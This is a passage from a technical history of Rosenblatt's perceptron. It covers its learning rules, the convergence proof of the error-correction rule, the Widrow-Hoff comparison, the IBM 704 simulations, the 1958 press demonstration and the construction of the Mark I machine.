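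Suppose a pattern activates four units with values of 2, 1, 1 and −1. The sum is 3, so the response turns on. If it should have been off, the experimenter applies negative reinforcement and each active unit loses 1. The values are now 1, 0, 0 and −2, the sum is −1, and the response will be off the next time the pattern appears. The experimenter did not have to force the response, and could have repeated the punishment if once had not been enough. Rosenblatt concluded that such a perceptron can learn by trial and error.

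Source-sets must not overlap in this system, because a unit in the source-sets of both an "on" response and an "off" response would gain and lose the same amount, and its value would never change. In Rosenblatt's statement of the rule, the whole system is under either positive or negative reinforcement at any one time. If six of seven responses are right and the experimenter applies negative reinforcement to correct the seventh, the six correct ones are weakened too.

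A bivalent system can also work without reward and punishment. Active units can gain when their response is on and lose when it is off, while the experimenter decides which it should be. The umbrella rule works this way, with rain as "on" and a dry morning as "off". Rosenblatt thought that bivalent systems were particularly good at reducing the bias towards frequent or large patterns. Subtraction alone does not remove this bias completely, since ten extra dry mornings were enough to spoil the umbrella rule's weights. The version whose performance he calculated combined bivalent reinforcement with the gamma rule.

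Rosenblatt also liked these systems because one on-off response could stand for one feature of a pattern, such as light or dark. Performance falls as the number of mutually exclusive responses grows, so having 100 separate responses for 100 classes is a poor design. Seven on-off features have 128 combinations, enough for 100 classes. But this works only if the classes differ in features that the perceptron can recognize independently. If a dog is recognizable only as a whole, it needs its own response.

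A unit that switches from exciting its response to inhibiting it may look odd as a model of a nerve cell, so Rosenblatt described an alternative in which each A-unit is permanently excitatory or permanently inhibitory. Positive reinforcement strengthens the excitatory units, and negative reinforcement strengthens the inhibitory ones. In 1961 he showed that if every excitatory unit has an inhibitory partner with the same connections to the retina, the response receives exactly the same signals as in a system whose values change sign, though this requires twice as many A-units. If the two kinds have separate random connections, the average signals are the same but they vary more.

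### Forced learning

In forced learning the experimenter shows a pattern, sets the response that should go with it, and lets the active A-units change value. In 1961 Rosenblatt renamed the procedure "stimulus-controlled" reinforcement, because the pattern and the experimenter's classification determine every change, regardless of the perceptron's own answer. The bivalent table and the alpha and gamma rules specify how values change, and forced learning is a way of choosing the direction, so an experimenter can combine it with any of them.

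To measure the result, Rosenblatt imagined freezing the values after training and then testing the perceptron in one of two ways. The experimenter could show the same patterns again in exactly the same positions, or new patterns from the same classes in random positions. For both tests he used one approximate formula for the probability of preferring the right response to a given alternative:

P = P(N > 0) · φ(Z), with Z = (c₁n + c₂) / √(c₃n² + c₄n).

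Here P(N > 0) is the probability that the test pattern activates at least one effective unit in the right source-set, and n is the number of training patterns for each response. φ(Z) is the area under the normal curve to the left of Z, so it is 0.5, or chance, when Z is zero. The four constants depend on the wiring, the reinforcement rule and the patterns.

The term c₁n represents what the test pattern has in common with its class, and it grows with every example. The term c₂ represents the trace that the test pattern itself left during training, so it does not grow and is zero for a new pattern. After many examples, c₁n is so much larger than c₂ that having seen the pattern before makes no difference, and Z approaches c₁/√c₃ for both old and new patterns. When the experimenter arbitrarily assigns random scatterings of dots to responses, c₁ is zero, which is why the perceptron guesses at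 chance level on new scatterings and its memory of old ones fades.

The magazine article predicts accuracy on a task about as hard as telling squares from circles. Rosenblatt predicted that a perceptron with 100 A-units in each source-set, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify familiar patterns correctly with probability 0.92 and new ones with probability 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities would converge on 0.887. Accuracy on familiar patterns would fall because each pattern's own trace would count for less. More A-units would raise the limit towards 1.

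Forced learning keeps changing the values even when the perceptron would already have answered correctly, whereas the later error-correction rule changes them only after mistakes.

### A perceptron without an experimenter

Rosenblatt also wanted to know what a perceptron would do without being given the right answers. In what he called spontaneous learning, the perceptron responds to each pattern and the rule then reinforces whatever response occurred.

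The alpha rule gave disappointing results because a response could spread from one pattern to others that shared A-units with it. Suppose ten A-units send signals to one response, which is on when the sum of the active units' values is positive and off when it is negative. All values start at zero. Pattern A activates units 1 to 4 and pattern B activates units 4 to 7, so they share only unit 4. The experimenter shows A, the response happens to turn on, and units 1 to 4 each gain 1. When B appears, unit 4 contributes 1 and the other three active units contribute nothing, so the response turns on again and units 4 to 7 each gain 1. From then on, any pattern that includes one of these seven units turns the response on and strengthens the tendency further. If the first response had been off, the same process would have spread "off" instead.

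The drift occurs because the alpha rule never reduces a response's strength for overlap, so even a slight resemblance carries the first answer over to the next pattern. According to the magazine article, such a perceptron ends up giving the same answer to everything it sees, so its answers provide no information about its surroundings. Rosenblatt noted in 1961 that an alpha perceptron could form two classes if some patterns shared no A-units, or if the values started out unequal. But he expected one class to absorb the other in most cases, and any division that survived to be essentially random.

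The gamma rule gives a different result with the same two patterns. In its 1961 form, turning the response on for A leaves units 1 to 4 at +0.6 and the other six at −0.4. Pattern B now sends 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the response turns off. Reinforcing "off" for B lowers units 4 to 7 by 0.6 and raises the rest by 0.4, after which A sends +3 and B sends −3. The perceptron now puts the two patterns in separate classes, and repetition increases the difference between their signals.

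Rosenblatt had no complete analysis of what gamma perceptrons do without a teacher. He cited an unpublished proof by H. Kesten that, if values can grow without limit, each pattern eventually settles in one of the two classes and stays there. The proof does not rule out every pattern settling in the same class. When two classes form, they tend to reflect where patterns fall on the retina. A square and a circle in the same corner share many A-units and would probably go together, while a square in the opposite corner would go into the other class.

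### Letting values decay

By the summer of 1958 Rosenblatt believed he had found a general solution, which was to let every value decay at a rate proportional to its size. He called perceptrons without decay class C and those with it class C′.

Decay stops values from growing without limit. Suppose a value loses a tenth of its size at every step and gains 1 whenever its unit is reinforced. If reinforcement happens in half of all steps, the value settles at around 5, where the average gain of 0.5 balances the average loss. If it happens in one step out of ten, the value settles at around 1. After fifty steps, only about half a per cent (0.9⁵⁰) of an accidental gain remains. Without decay, the first few accidental responses would affect the values for as long as the perceptron ran.

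Rosenblatt stated as an "existence theorem" that a class C′ perceptron can be expected to divide the patterns of any environment into classes "without any assistance or training by a human operator", and that these classes will tend to reflect similarity between patterns. In the 1958 paper he described the case of two dissimilar classes. The rule reinforces every response, right or wrong, and the perceptron approaches a stable condition in which it responds with "1" to members of one class and "0" to members of the other. He left the proof for a later report but wrote that simulations had already demonstrated the effect.

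Decay alone does not seem sufficient to separate the classes. In the alpha example above, the values would shrink but remain positive, so a perceptron that had begun to answer "on" to everything would keep doing so. Separating the classes also requires pushing dissimilar patterns apart, which the gamma rule can do by subtracting the overlap expected from chance. Decay then lets the perceptron abandon a poor early division.

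Competition between responses can also give each class its own response, as the Mark I manual explains. The operator wires each R-unit to inhibit all those with higher numbers and turns on the decay. At first, members of one class may activate different R-units, say numbers 1 and 3. As more of them appear, number 1 begins to turn on for every member and prevents number 3 from turning on. Number 3 then receives no more reinforcement for that class, the values in its source-set decay, and it becomes available for a class that has no response yet. Hay and colleagues added that learning is fastest at a particular decay rate.

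## The error-correction rule and the proof that it succeeds

The error-correction rule, which textbooks now call the perceptron rule, changes the weights only after a wrong answer, whereas forced learning also changes them after a right one. Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that if some set of weights can classify all the training examples correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

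### The rule and where it came from

Write the inputs for one example as a list of numbers x, the weights as a list w of the same length, and the right answer as a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The weighted sum w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The unit answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The rule is then:

if y(w·x) ≤ 0, replace w by w + yx; otherwise leave w alone.

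The product y(w·x) is positive exactly when an example's weighted sum w·x has the same sign as its label y. A sum of zero favours neither class, so it counts as a mistake. After a mistake, the rule adds the inputs to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts them if it is −1. Either change moves the sum for that example in the right direction, though one correction may not move it far enough to fix the mistake.

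In a perceptron, x is the pattern of active A-units, with 1 for on and 0 for off. A correction therefore changes the value of each active A-unit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. A weight on an input that is always 1 can replace the threshold. In the umbrella example, a weight of −2.5 would replace the threshold of 3, because a whole-number sum is above 2.5 only if it is 3 or more.

The ten extra dry mornings that made the umbrella weights wrong would not change the weights under this rule. Weights of 1, 3 and 1 already give cloud and wind a sum of 2, which is below the threshold, so the answer is correct and no correction is needed.

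Rosenblatt reached the rule in stages. The reward and punishment he described in 1958 still changed the values after right answers. The rule itself appears in the Mark I manual by Hay and colleagues, from February 1960, as the "error correction technique". The machine answers first, and the operator reinforces only wrong responses, holding the correction on until the answer changes. Hay and colleagues described this as a modification of forced learning that generally leads to better learning, and cited Rosenblatt's report on convergence from the same month.

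In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), Rosenblatt formally defined the error-correction rule and distinguished corrections of a fixed size from corrections just large enough to bring the sum to a chosen level. Suppose a pattern activates four A-units, their sum is −10, and it should be positive. If each fixed correction adds 1 to each unit's weight, the sum goes to −6, −2 and then +2, which takes three corrections. If the chosen level is +1, a variable correction adds 2.75 to each weight and finishes in one step. His theorem covers both kinds of correction.

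He also showed that forced learning can destroy a solution it has already found, as the extra dry mornings did to the umbrella weights. Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out that forced learning succeeds if the experimenter shows each pattern with the right frequency. But finding those frequencies is as hard as finding the weights.

### Learning OR in nine corrections

The logical operation OR has only four examples, so the whole training run fits in a small table. Each example is a list (1, x₁, x₂), where 1 is the constant input and x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs to OR. The label is −1 when both inputs are 0 and +1 in the other three cases. The weights start at (0, 0, 0), and each pass presents the examples in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The table shows only the steps where the rule corrects the weights.

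| Correction | Pass | Example | Label | Sum before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 00 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 01 | +1 | −1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | +1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | 2 | 00 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 5 | 3 | 00 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 6 | 3 | 01 | +1 | 0 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 7 | 4 | 00 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | +1 | 0 | (0, 2, 2) |
| 9 | 5 | 00 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 2, 2) |

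In the sixth pass the four sums are −1, 1, 1 and 3. All have the right sign, so training is over.

Progress is uneven. Correction 4 fixes no pattern, since it only lowers the sum for 00 from 1 to 0. Correction 6 fixes 01 but returns the sum for 00 to 0, undoing correction 5. From these steps alone, the corrections might seem able to continue for ever, and a proof has to rule this out.

### Why the corrections must stop

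Novikoff (1963) gave the simplest argument in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*. It compares two facts about the length of the weight list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose some weight vector u of length 1 separates the two classes with a margin g > 0, meaning that y(u·x) is at least g for every example. Such a u must exist, but nobody has to know it. Suppose also that no example vector is longer than R and that the learned weights start at zero.

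Each correction adds yx to w, so it adds y(u·x), which is at least g, to u·w. After k corrections u·w is therefore at least kg. The sum u·w cannot exceed the length of w, because u has length 1 (this is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). So

|w| ≥ kg.

On the other hand, the squared length of the weights after a correction is

|w + yx|² = |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|².

The rule makes a correction only when y(w·x) is zero or negative, so the middle term never adds anything. The last term is at most R². After k corrections, then,

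|w|² ≤ kR².

Together the two inequalities give k²g² ≤ kR², and dividing by kg² gives

k ≤ (R/g)².

The length of w must grow at least in proportion to the number of corrections, but no faster than the square root of that number. Both conditions can hold only for a limited number of corrections.

For OR, the longest example is (1, 1, 1), so R² is 3. Any separating weights can be scaled so that every y(w·x) is at least 1. The example 00 then requires a constant weight of −1 or lower, and 01 and 10 require the other two weights to be at least 2. The shortest such weights are (−1, 2, 2), which have length 3, so the largest possible g is 1/3. The bound is 3 ÷ (1/9) = 27 corrections, and the run above took nine. Its final weights have length 3, which is exactly kg, the minimum the first inequality allows. Their squared length is 9, far below the second inequality's limit of 27.

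The weights need not start at zero. If OR training starts from (10, 0, 0), the same argument gives a bound of 60 corrections, and the rule reaches (−1, 2, 2) after 19. The examples can also come in any order, as long as each one keeps recurring.

### Who proved it

Rosenblatt was the first to publish the theorem, in his report of February 1960, but he conceded in the book that his original proof was not rigorous. H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph, H. Kesten and others produced later versions, and he wrote that the proof in the book owed much to each of them. He thought Joseph and Block had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship of several chapters. Seymour Papert had proposed a shorter proof, but Rosenblatt found logical errors in it and thought that correcting them would make it longer.

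For weights that start at zero and corrections of fixed size, the proof in the book tracks |w|² − 2Mk, where k is the number of corrections so far and M is the largest number of A-units that any pattern activates. Each correction lowers this quantity by at least M, and Rosenblatt showed that it cannot fall below a floor if a solution exists. His bound on the number of corrections was nM/c, where n is the number of patterns and c is a constant that is small when corrections for different patterns nearly cancel one another. For OR, c is about 0.27 and the bound is 44, which is looser than the bound of 27. Rosenblatt called his bounds "quite poor" as estimates of the actual number of steps.

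Novikoff, of the Stanford Research Institute, presented his proof at a symposium in April 1962 and issued it as a report the following January. He attributed the theorem to Rosenblatt and his collaborators and claimed only a shorter and more transparent proof. He said it was already one of the most often re-proved results in the field, and that early "cloudy statements" had made some people doubt it was true. He proved that the number of corrections is finite without writing down the bound (R/g)², but that bound follows from his two inequalities when the weights start at zero and the weighted sum only has to have the right sign. After finishing, he learned that S. Agmon had studied similar procedures in 1954 for solving systems of linear inequalities. None was identical to Rosenblatt's, but they address the same kind of problem, since each training example requires the inequality y(w·x) >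 0 to hold.

Rosenblatt also proved that a much cruder rule works. After each mistake, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the values of the active units. If the values can take only a finite number of settings, the patterns arrive in random order, and some sequence of changes leads to a solution, then the perceptron will reach a solution with probability 1. The values change at random until they give no wrong answers, and then they stop changing because right answers cause no change. Choosing the right direction for each correction makes learning faster.

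### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem applies only if the training examples are linearly separable, because the proof assumes that u exists. If they are not separable, as with exclusive-or (XOR), the rule goes on making corrections for as long as it is given examples. Rosenblatt showed that if there are more patterns than A-units, at least one way of assigning the patterns to two classes has no solution. As the number of patterns grows, the chance that a randomly chosen assignment has a solution falls towards zero.

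An experimenter who still sees errors after a thousand passes cannot tell whether the task is impossible or training just needs more time. The bound does not help, because calculating g requires weights that separate the examples, which is what training is supposed to find.

A weaker result holds for data that no weights can separate. In *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins*, Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues (2026) describe a known bound for a perceptron with one list of weights per class. It limits the number of mistakes relative to any fixed set of weights, so the perceptron cannot do arbitrarily worse than the best set. But the bound grows with the number of examples, and the weights may never settle. In their experiments, the researchers kept the weights from the pass with the highest accuracy on the training examples.

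Even for separable data, the number of corrections can be large. Suppose there are two examples, one from each class, with measurements of 1.0 and 1.1 and a constant input of 1 as before. If each pass shows the 1.0 example first, the rule needs 80 corrections over 41 passes to reach the weights (−2, 1.9). The margin g is about 0.034, and the bound on corrections is 1,858. If the second measurement were 1.01, the bound would rise to about 162,000.

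How the inputs are coded also affects the efficiency of training. Nilsson and Singleton (1964), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Learning Machine Training Rules*, compared training on patterns of 1s and 0s with training on patterns of +1s and −1s. The OR task shows why efficiency might differ. If "off" is −1 instead of 0, the bound on corrections drops from 27 to 9, and the rule finishes after three corrections, with weights of (1, 1, 1).

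The order of the examples makes a smaller difference. If each pass presents the OR examples in reverse, starting with 11, the rule reaches (−1, 2, 2) after seven corrections instead of nine. Novikoff remarked that if one example, multiplied by its label, is the sum of others multiplied by theirs, then one correction on it has the same effect on the weights as one correction on each of the others. In OR, 11 is the sum of the other three after this multiplication, since (1, 1, 1) = (−1, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0). The reversed run makes one correction on 11 in place of one on each of the other three, so it needs two fewer. For the same reason, a perceptron that gets the other three right must also get 11 right, and the original run never needed a correction on it.

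The theorem also does not guarantee which solution the rule finds. Rosenblatt proved that whenever one solution exists, there is a region of them, and training stops at the first point it reaches in that region. If training on OR started with the weights (−1, 2, 100), all four answers would be right and the rule would change nothing. But changing x₂ from 0 to 0.02 would then turn the unit on when both inputs are meant to be off. With the weights (−1, 2, 2), the answers would stay correct for any disturbance of x₂ below 0.5.

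The theorem concerns only the training examples. A perceptron can classify all of them correctly and still do badly on new patterns, and Rosenblatt listed poor generalization to new stimuli among the main deficiencies of his three-layer perceptrons.

### A stricter definition of a mistake

One way to get better separators is to count an answer as a mistake unless it is right by a clear margin. Rosenblatt's theorem already allowed for this, because he could require the sum to exceed a fixed amount before accepting the answer. Rachkovskij and colleagues instead make the margin relative to the sum.

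In their perceptrons each class has its own list of weights, and the answer is the class with the highest sum. After a mistake, the ordinary rule adds the example to the weights of the right class and subtracts it from the weights of the class that beat it. The stricter rule makes the same change whenever the right class fails to beat its closest rival by a fraction α of its own sum. If α is 0.2 and the right class has a sum of 10, a rival with 9 triggers a correction even though the answer was right, and a rival with 7 does not. A fixed margin matters less as the weights grow, because a lead of 1 is large when the sums are around 5 but tiny when they are around 500. A relative margin stays equally strict throughout training because it grows with the sum.

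They tested this on artificial data with three classes, two measurements per example, and only five training examples per class. The ordinary perceptron classified all the training examples correctly but only 78.7% of new ones. The stricter version scored between 83.1% and 94.9% for α from 0.1 to 0.9. The top figure overstates the likely gain because a user would have to choose α without seeing the test results, but even the worst of these settings beat the ordinary rule.

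The stricter rule has a weaker guarantee, because the paper bounds the number of mistakes only when α is less than γ²/R², where γ is the margin for several classes. If that ratio were 1/27, α would have to stay below about 0.04. In practice nobody knows γ in advance, so the paper recommends choosing α by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data.

### Widrow and Hoff's rule

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, two electrical engineers at Stanford University, published a different rule for a single unit of the same kind. It compares the weighted sum itself with the label, before the threshold turns the sum into an answer:

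replace w by w + η(y − w·x)x,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The change is proportional to the difference between the label and the sum, so it is zero only if the sum equals the label exactly.

The OR weights (−1, 2, 2) give sums of −1, 1, 1 and 3, so every answer is right and the perceptron rule leaves the weights unchanged. Widrow and Hoff's rule still changes them, because the sum for 11 is 3 and its label is 1. With η at 0.1, the weights become (−1.2, 1.8, 1.8), and the squared differences between sums and labels, added over the four examples, fall from 4 to 2.32. With small steps and many passes, the weights approach (−0.5, 1, 1), where this total reaches its minimum of 1.

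Widrow and Hoff's rule minimizes squared error, so it behaves sensibly even on data that no weights can separate. With small steps, its weights settle close to those with the smallest squared error, while the perceptron rule's weights never settle on such data. However, the weights with the smallest squared error do not always give the fewest wrong answers. Take a single measurement, with examples at 0 and 1 labelled −1 and examples at 2 and 10 labelled +1. A boundary at 1.5 separates them, and the perceptron rule is certain to find a separating boundary. The weights with the smallest squared error give the example at 2 a sum of about −0.22, and so misclassify it. The example at 10 causes this error, because a line steep enough to get 2 right would far overshoot the label at 10.

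Modern gradient training resembles Widrow and Hoff's rule more than Rosenblatt's. It uses a smooth measure of error, called a loss, and calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Widrow and Hoff's rule does this for one unit and squared error. Classifiers today usually produce a probability instead of the weighted sum w·x, but the change to the last layer of weights has the same form, with the probability in place of w·x. If a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9, training still adjusts the weights in proportion to the remaining 0.1.

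The perceptron rule can also be written as a gradient method, though the fit is imperfect. Rachkovskij and colleagues describe a loss that is zero for a right answer and otherwise equals the amount by which the sum falls on the wrong side of the boundary. A step of size 1 down the slope of this loss gives Rosenblatt's correction. But the loss is also zero when all the weights are zero, so a method that started there and stopped at zero loss would never change the weights. Rosenblatt's rule does change them, because it treats a sum of zero as a mistake. In the OR run, seven of the nine corrections came at a sum of exactly zero.

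## The IBM 704 simulations and the Mark I machine

Rosenblatt worked out on paper what a perceptron should be able to learn. His group then tested perceptrons, first on an IBM 704 computer from the autumn of 1957 and later on a purpose-built machine, the Mark I.

### Running a network on a serial computer

The units of a perceptron all work at the same time, whereas the IBM 704 carried out one instruction after another. Rosenblatt explained in his magazine article that the computer could imitate the network by examining each connection and A-unit in turn, calculating the signals that a physical network would send, and then working out the response to a series of visual forms.

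A program of this kind can store the retina as a list of 0s and 1s, one for each S-unit. For each A-unit, it stores which S-units connect to it, the sign of each connection, and the unit's current value. Suppose an A-unit has excitatory connections from points 17, 203 and 388, an inhibitory connection from point 45, a threshold of 2 and a value of 5. If the pattern lights points 17 and 203 but not 388 or 45, the inputs sum to 2, which reaches the threshold, so the program adds 5 to a running total for the unit's response. If the pattern also lights point 45, the sum is only 1 and the unit contributes nothing.

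The program then moves on to the next A-unit. After the last one, it compares the totals for the competing responses and chooses the response with the larger total. In forced learning, the experimenter chooses the response instead. Finally, the program goes back through the active A-units in the chosen source-set and changes their values, adding 1 to each under the alpha rule.

The computation grows with the number of connections. A perceptron with 500 A-units and ten connections to each needs 5,000 additions to respond to one pattern. The 704 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, so the additions alone would take a little under half a second, and looking up the connections would take more time. Rosenblatt wrote that no digital computer could approach the perceptron in speed. That might be true of a network of fast electronic parts, but the machine his laboratory later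 built changed its values with electric motors and could take up to a minute on one pattern.

A simulation tests the mathematics of the theory. It cannot show whether brains work the same way, because a simulated network obeys the theory's rules by construction. Rosenblatt's formulas gave the average performance of a whole class of perceptrons with the same threshold and the same numbers of connections, and they assumed that the total signal reaching a response follows a normal curve. Each simulation draws one wiring at random and counts its right answers. Several runs with different wirings show whether the predicted average is correct and how far individual perceptrons depart from it.

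### The predicted learning curves

Rosenblatt calculated the accuracies he published in 1958 for squares and circles, which were 0.92 on familiar patterns and 0.85 on new ones. These figures were for source-sets of 100 A-units, and he plotted similar curves for 200 and 500. He wrote in the same article that the simulations confirmed all the main predictions. But he gave no counts of right and wrong answers, so the article has no measured accuracy to compare with the 0.92.

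*Principles of Neurodynamics* shows more clearly where such numbers come from. In a standard task Rosenblatt used there, a perceptron has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on a retina of 20 by 20 points. Each bar is 4 points wide and 20 long. Opposite edges of the retina join up, so a bar that runs off the top reappears at the bottom, and there are 20 horizontal bars and 20 vertical ones. The experimenter shows every bar once, forces the right response each time, and then tests the perceptron on one of the bars.

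Across all the perceptrons in a class, the signal that reaches the R-unit for this test bar has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. If the right answer requires a positive signal, the probability of getting it is

P = φ(μ/σ),

where φ is again the area under the normal curve. Rosenblatt tabulated μ²/σ², which grows in proportion to the number of A-units. For 100 A-units with three excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of 2, he calculated 2.912. The square root is 1.71, which gives an accuracy of about 0.96. With 300 A-units the ratio triples to about 8.7, and the accuracy rises to 0.998.

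He also considered a much less natural task on the same bars. The experimenter numbers the bars in each direction by position and puts the even-numbered bars in one class and the odd-numbered ones in the other. The bars that most resemble any given bar, because they overlap it by three quarters of its area, are then always in the opposite class. The best wiring is different for the two tasks. Rosenblatt's ratios for 100 A-units and a threshold of 2 correspond to these accuracies:

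| Connections to each A-unit | Horizontal or vertical | Even or odd |
|---|---|---|
| 3 excitatory, 1 inhibitory | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 5 excitatory, 7 inhibitory | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The first wiring was the best Rosenblatt found for separating horizontal from vertical, and the second was the best he tried for separating even from odd. He concluded that each A-unit should have more connections when the classes are more alike. Choosing the best wiring therefore requires some idea of the task in advance, even though the individual connections are chosen at random.

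### Simulated learning

Rosenblatt described the 704 experiments in *Perceptron Simulation Experiments*, a June 1959 laboratory report that the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IRE* printed in March 1960. The report compared theoretical and simulated learning curves for both forced and spontaneous learning. Hay and colleagues drew on it for their advice about the best rate of memory decay.

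By the summer of 1958, the first simulations of spontaneous learning on the 704 had confirmed Rosenblatt's prediction that a perceptron with neither a teacher nor decay ends up giving the same answer to every input. The program for testing perceptrons with decay was only then "in operation", so Rosenblatt had not yet reported any simulation supporting his theorem that they would form meaningful classes.

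Rosenblatt had no formula for the learning curve under error correction. Each change depends on the perceptron's earlier answers, so the calculation that works for forced learning is hard to carry out. He therefore relied on the Mark I and on simulations, which Carl Kesler ran on a different computer, a Burroughs 220 at Cornell University.

Kesler's runs on the bar task used 25 perceptrons, each with 300 A-units and the wiring that was best in theory. The perceptrons learned faster at first when the bars appeared in random order, but they eventually did better when shown all the horizontal bars and then all the vertical ones, repeatedly. Both orders gave much better results than the theoretical curve for forced learning, which assumed a random series in which some bars appear more often than others by chance. According to the formula, forced learning with 300 units can reach 0.998 after long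 training with every bar shown equally often, so on this easy task error correction should mainly have the advantage of learning faster.

Squares and triangles took longer to learn. Each shape covered 80 of the 400 points and could appear anywhere on the retina, so there were 800 possible patterns instead of 40. A square and a triangle can also overlap far more than a horizontal and a vertical bar. Rosenblatt thought the larger number of patterns was the main reason learning was slower, because with so many patterns a perceptron needs many more examples to get a representative sample.

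The coin-tossing version of error correction showed that a convergence theorem may give little information about learning speed. Ten simulated perceptrons learned the bars with ordinary error correction, and all were perfect within 300 training patterns. When the same ten used the coin-tossing version, only two were perfect by the time the experiment stopped at 2,000 patterns.

Another set of runs tested whether completely random wiring was a good choice, since a cell in a biological eye tends to receive signals from one small area of the retina. The programmers gave each simulated A-unit a centre on the retina and made nearby points more likely to connect to it. On squares and triangles, the best such perceptrons stayed within one percentage point of the fully random ones throughout training. On bars they did slightly better. Rosenblatt concluded that concentrating the connections helps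 little when the patterns are large, but he had not tried elongated areas, which he thought might respond better to edges and directions.

Rosenblatt also used simulation to study individual A-units. A. Geoffrion wrote a program that tested 10,000 random A-units and counted how many horizontal and how many vertical bars activated each one. Rosenblatt called units that responded equally to both kinds "duds", because training raises their values about as often as it lowers them. The useful units were the minority with a strong bias towards one kind of bar. They had this bias by chance, and training gave them large values.

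### The demonstration of July 1958

On 7 July 1958 Rosenblatt showed reporters in Washington, D.C., a simulated perceptron running on the United States Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a five-ton vacuum-tube computer. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* lists this as the perceptron's first public demonstration and places it at the Bureau. The regular simulations ran on another 704, at the laboratory in Buffalo.

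*The New York Times* carried the story the next day under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". It reported that the computer received cards with squares marked on either the left or the right. The computer did not distinguish between them for the first fifty trials, then began to register a "Q" for the left-hand squares and an "O" for the right-hand ones.

Left versus right is close to the easiest distinction a perceptron can learn, because squares on opposite sides of the retina have no S-units in common and so tend to activate different A-units. The test also did not require the perceptron to distinguish shapes, since every card carried squares. According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt said the computer had undergone a "self-induced change in the wiring diagram". This sounds like spontaneous learning, and if it was, the result fits his later finding that a perceptron without a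 teacher tends to sort patterns by their position on the retina.

The Navy described the program to the reporters as the embryo of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It expected to have the first real perceptron in about a year and planned to spend about $100,000 on it. Rosenblatt told the reporters that this would be the first device to think as the human brain does. He said it would make mistakes at first and grow wiser with experience, and that perceptrons might one day explore the planets.

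In the preface to his book, Rosenblatt named the press coverage as one of three main reasons why many scientists had reacted badly to the perceptron. He compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". But some of the boldest claims came from the Navy and from Rosenblatt himself. The Navy told reporters that the machine would recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control", and the same phrase appears in the opening paragraph of Rosenblatt's own magazine article from that summer. He also suggested in the article that perceptrons might eventually translate speech, prepare abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft and ride in spacecraft as robot passengers. Near the end he warned that practical applications were not close, and that the cost of an A-unit would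 first have to fall to a few hundredths of its current level.

Rosenblatt was more careful later. In a 1960 answer reprinted by punctum books, he said his group wanted to duplicate human learning "if it is possible to do so", or at least to understand how it works. He considered it an empirical question whether a better way of learning existed, and he did not think he could answer it yet.

### Building the Mark I

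The Mark I was most likely completed in 1959. Many accounts say 1958, probably because they confuse the machine with the Washington demonstration, where reporters saw a program running on an ordinary computer. The Mark I was still unfinished in the summer of 1958, but its manual of February 1960 describes a complete machine that people had already rewired. It had 512 association cells, fewer than the roughly 1,000 planned for the machine that the *Times* had described. Rosenblatt credited most of the engineering to Charles Wightman and Francis Martin, and the programme of experiments to John Hay.

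According to the manual by Hay and colleagues, the Mark I received images through a modified camera, which held 400 photoresistors in 20 rows of 20 where the film would normally go. A photoresistor conducts electricity better when light falls on it. If one received enough light, its amplifier closed a relay, a switch operated by an electric current, and that S-unit produced 24 volts. Otherwise it produced nothing, so the machine registered no shades of grey. A panel of 400 neon lamps showed the operator which S-units were on, and a panel of switches below it let the operator enter a pattern by hand.

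Wires on plugboards carried these signals to the A-units, as +24 volts for an excitatory connection and −24 volts for an inhibitory one. Each A-unit added its inputs and closed a relay of its own if the sum exceeded a threshold voltage, which was the same for all 512. To set a threshold of θ inputs, the operator chose

24(θ − 1) + 8 volts.

For a threshold of 2 this gives 32 volts. An A-unit with one more active excitatory input than active inhibitory inputs receives 24 volts and stays off, and one with two more receives 48 volts and turns on. The extra 8 volts allowed for small differences between the units.

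A 704 program chose the connections so that the operators' preferences would not affect them. An operator supplied the number of S-units and A-units, the number of excitatory and inhibitory connections for each A-unit, and a starting number for the random choice. The program then printed a list of the connections, with one A-unit to a page. Plugging them in was slow and expensive, and it wore out the sockets. An operator who made mistakes would sometimes find every socket of an S-unit already full when the list called for another wire. Hay and colleagues advised putting the wire in an adjacent socket and carrying on, because such errors would be random and would not bias the machine. Rosenblatt had found this tolerance lacking in earlier brain models.

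Each A-unit stored its value as the position of a potentiometer, a resistor with a sliding contact. Depending on that position, an active A-unit sent its R-unit between −11 and +11 volts. A small electric motor turned the potentiometer during training. Even at the full reinforcement voltage, a complete turn would have taken about 16 minutes. Learning did not require complete turns, because an R-unit could respond to a total input of about five thousandths of a volt, and slight movements of several motors could change its answer.

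The positions of the 512 potentiometers were the machine's entire memory, and they stayed in place when the power was off. Rosenblatt had objected that the nets of McCulloch and Pitts could not keep a memory through a period of total inactivity, as the Mark I could. The manual warns operators to check two switches before turning on the power, to avoid altering what the machine had learned the last time.

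Erasing the memory was harder than keeping it. If an operator just let the values decay, the motors stopped when the voltage driving them became too low. This left a small remainder of each value, with its original sign, that was large enough to influence the next experiment. The reset procedure therefore drove all the values to the same negative level and then let them decay towards zero. Each of these two stages took about ten minutes. In a short third stage, the zeroing units brought the average to zero.

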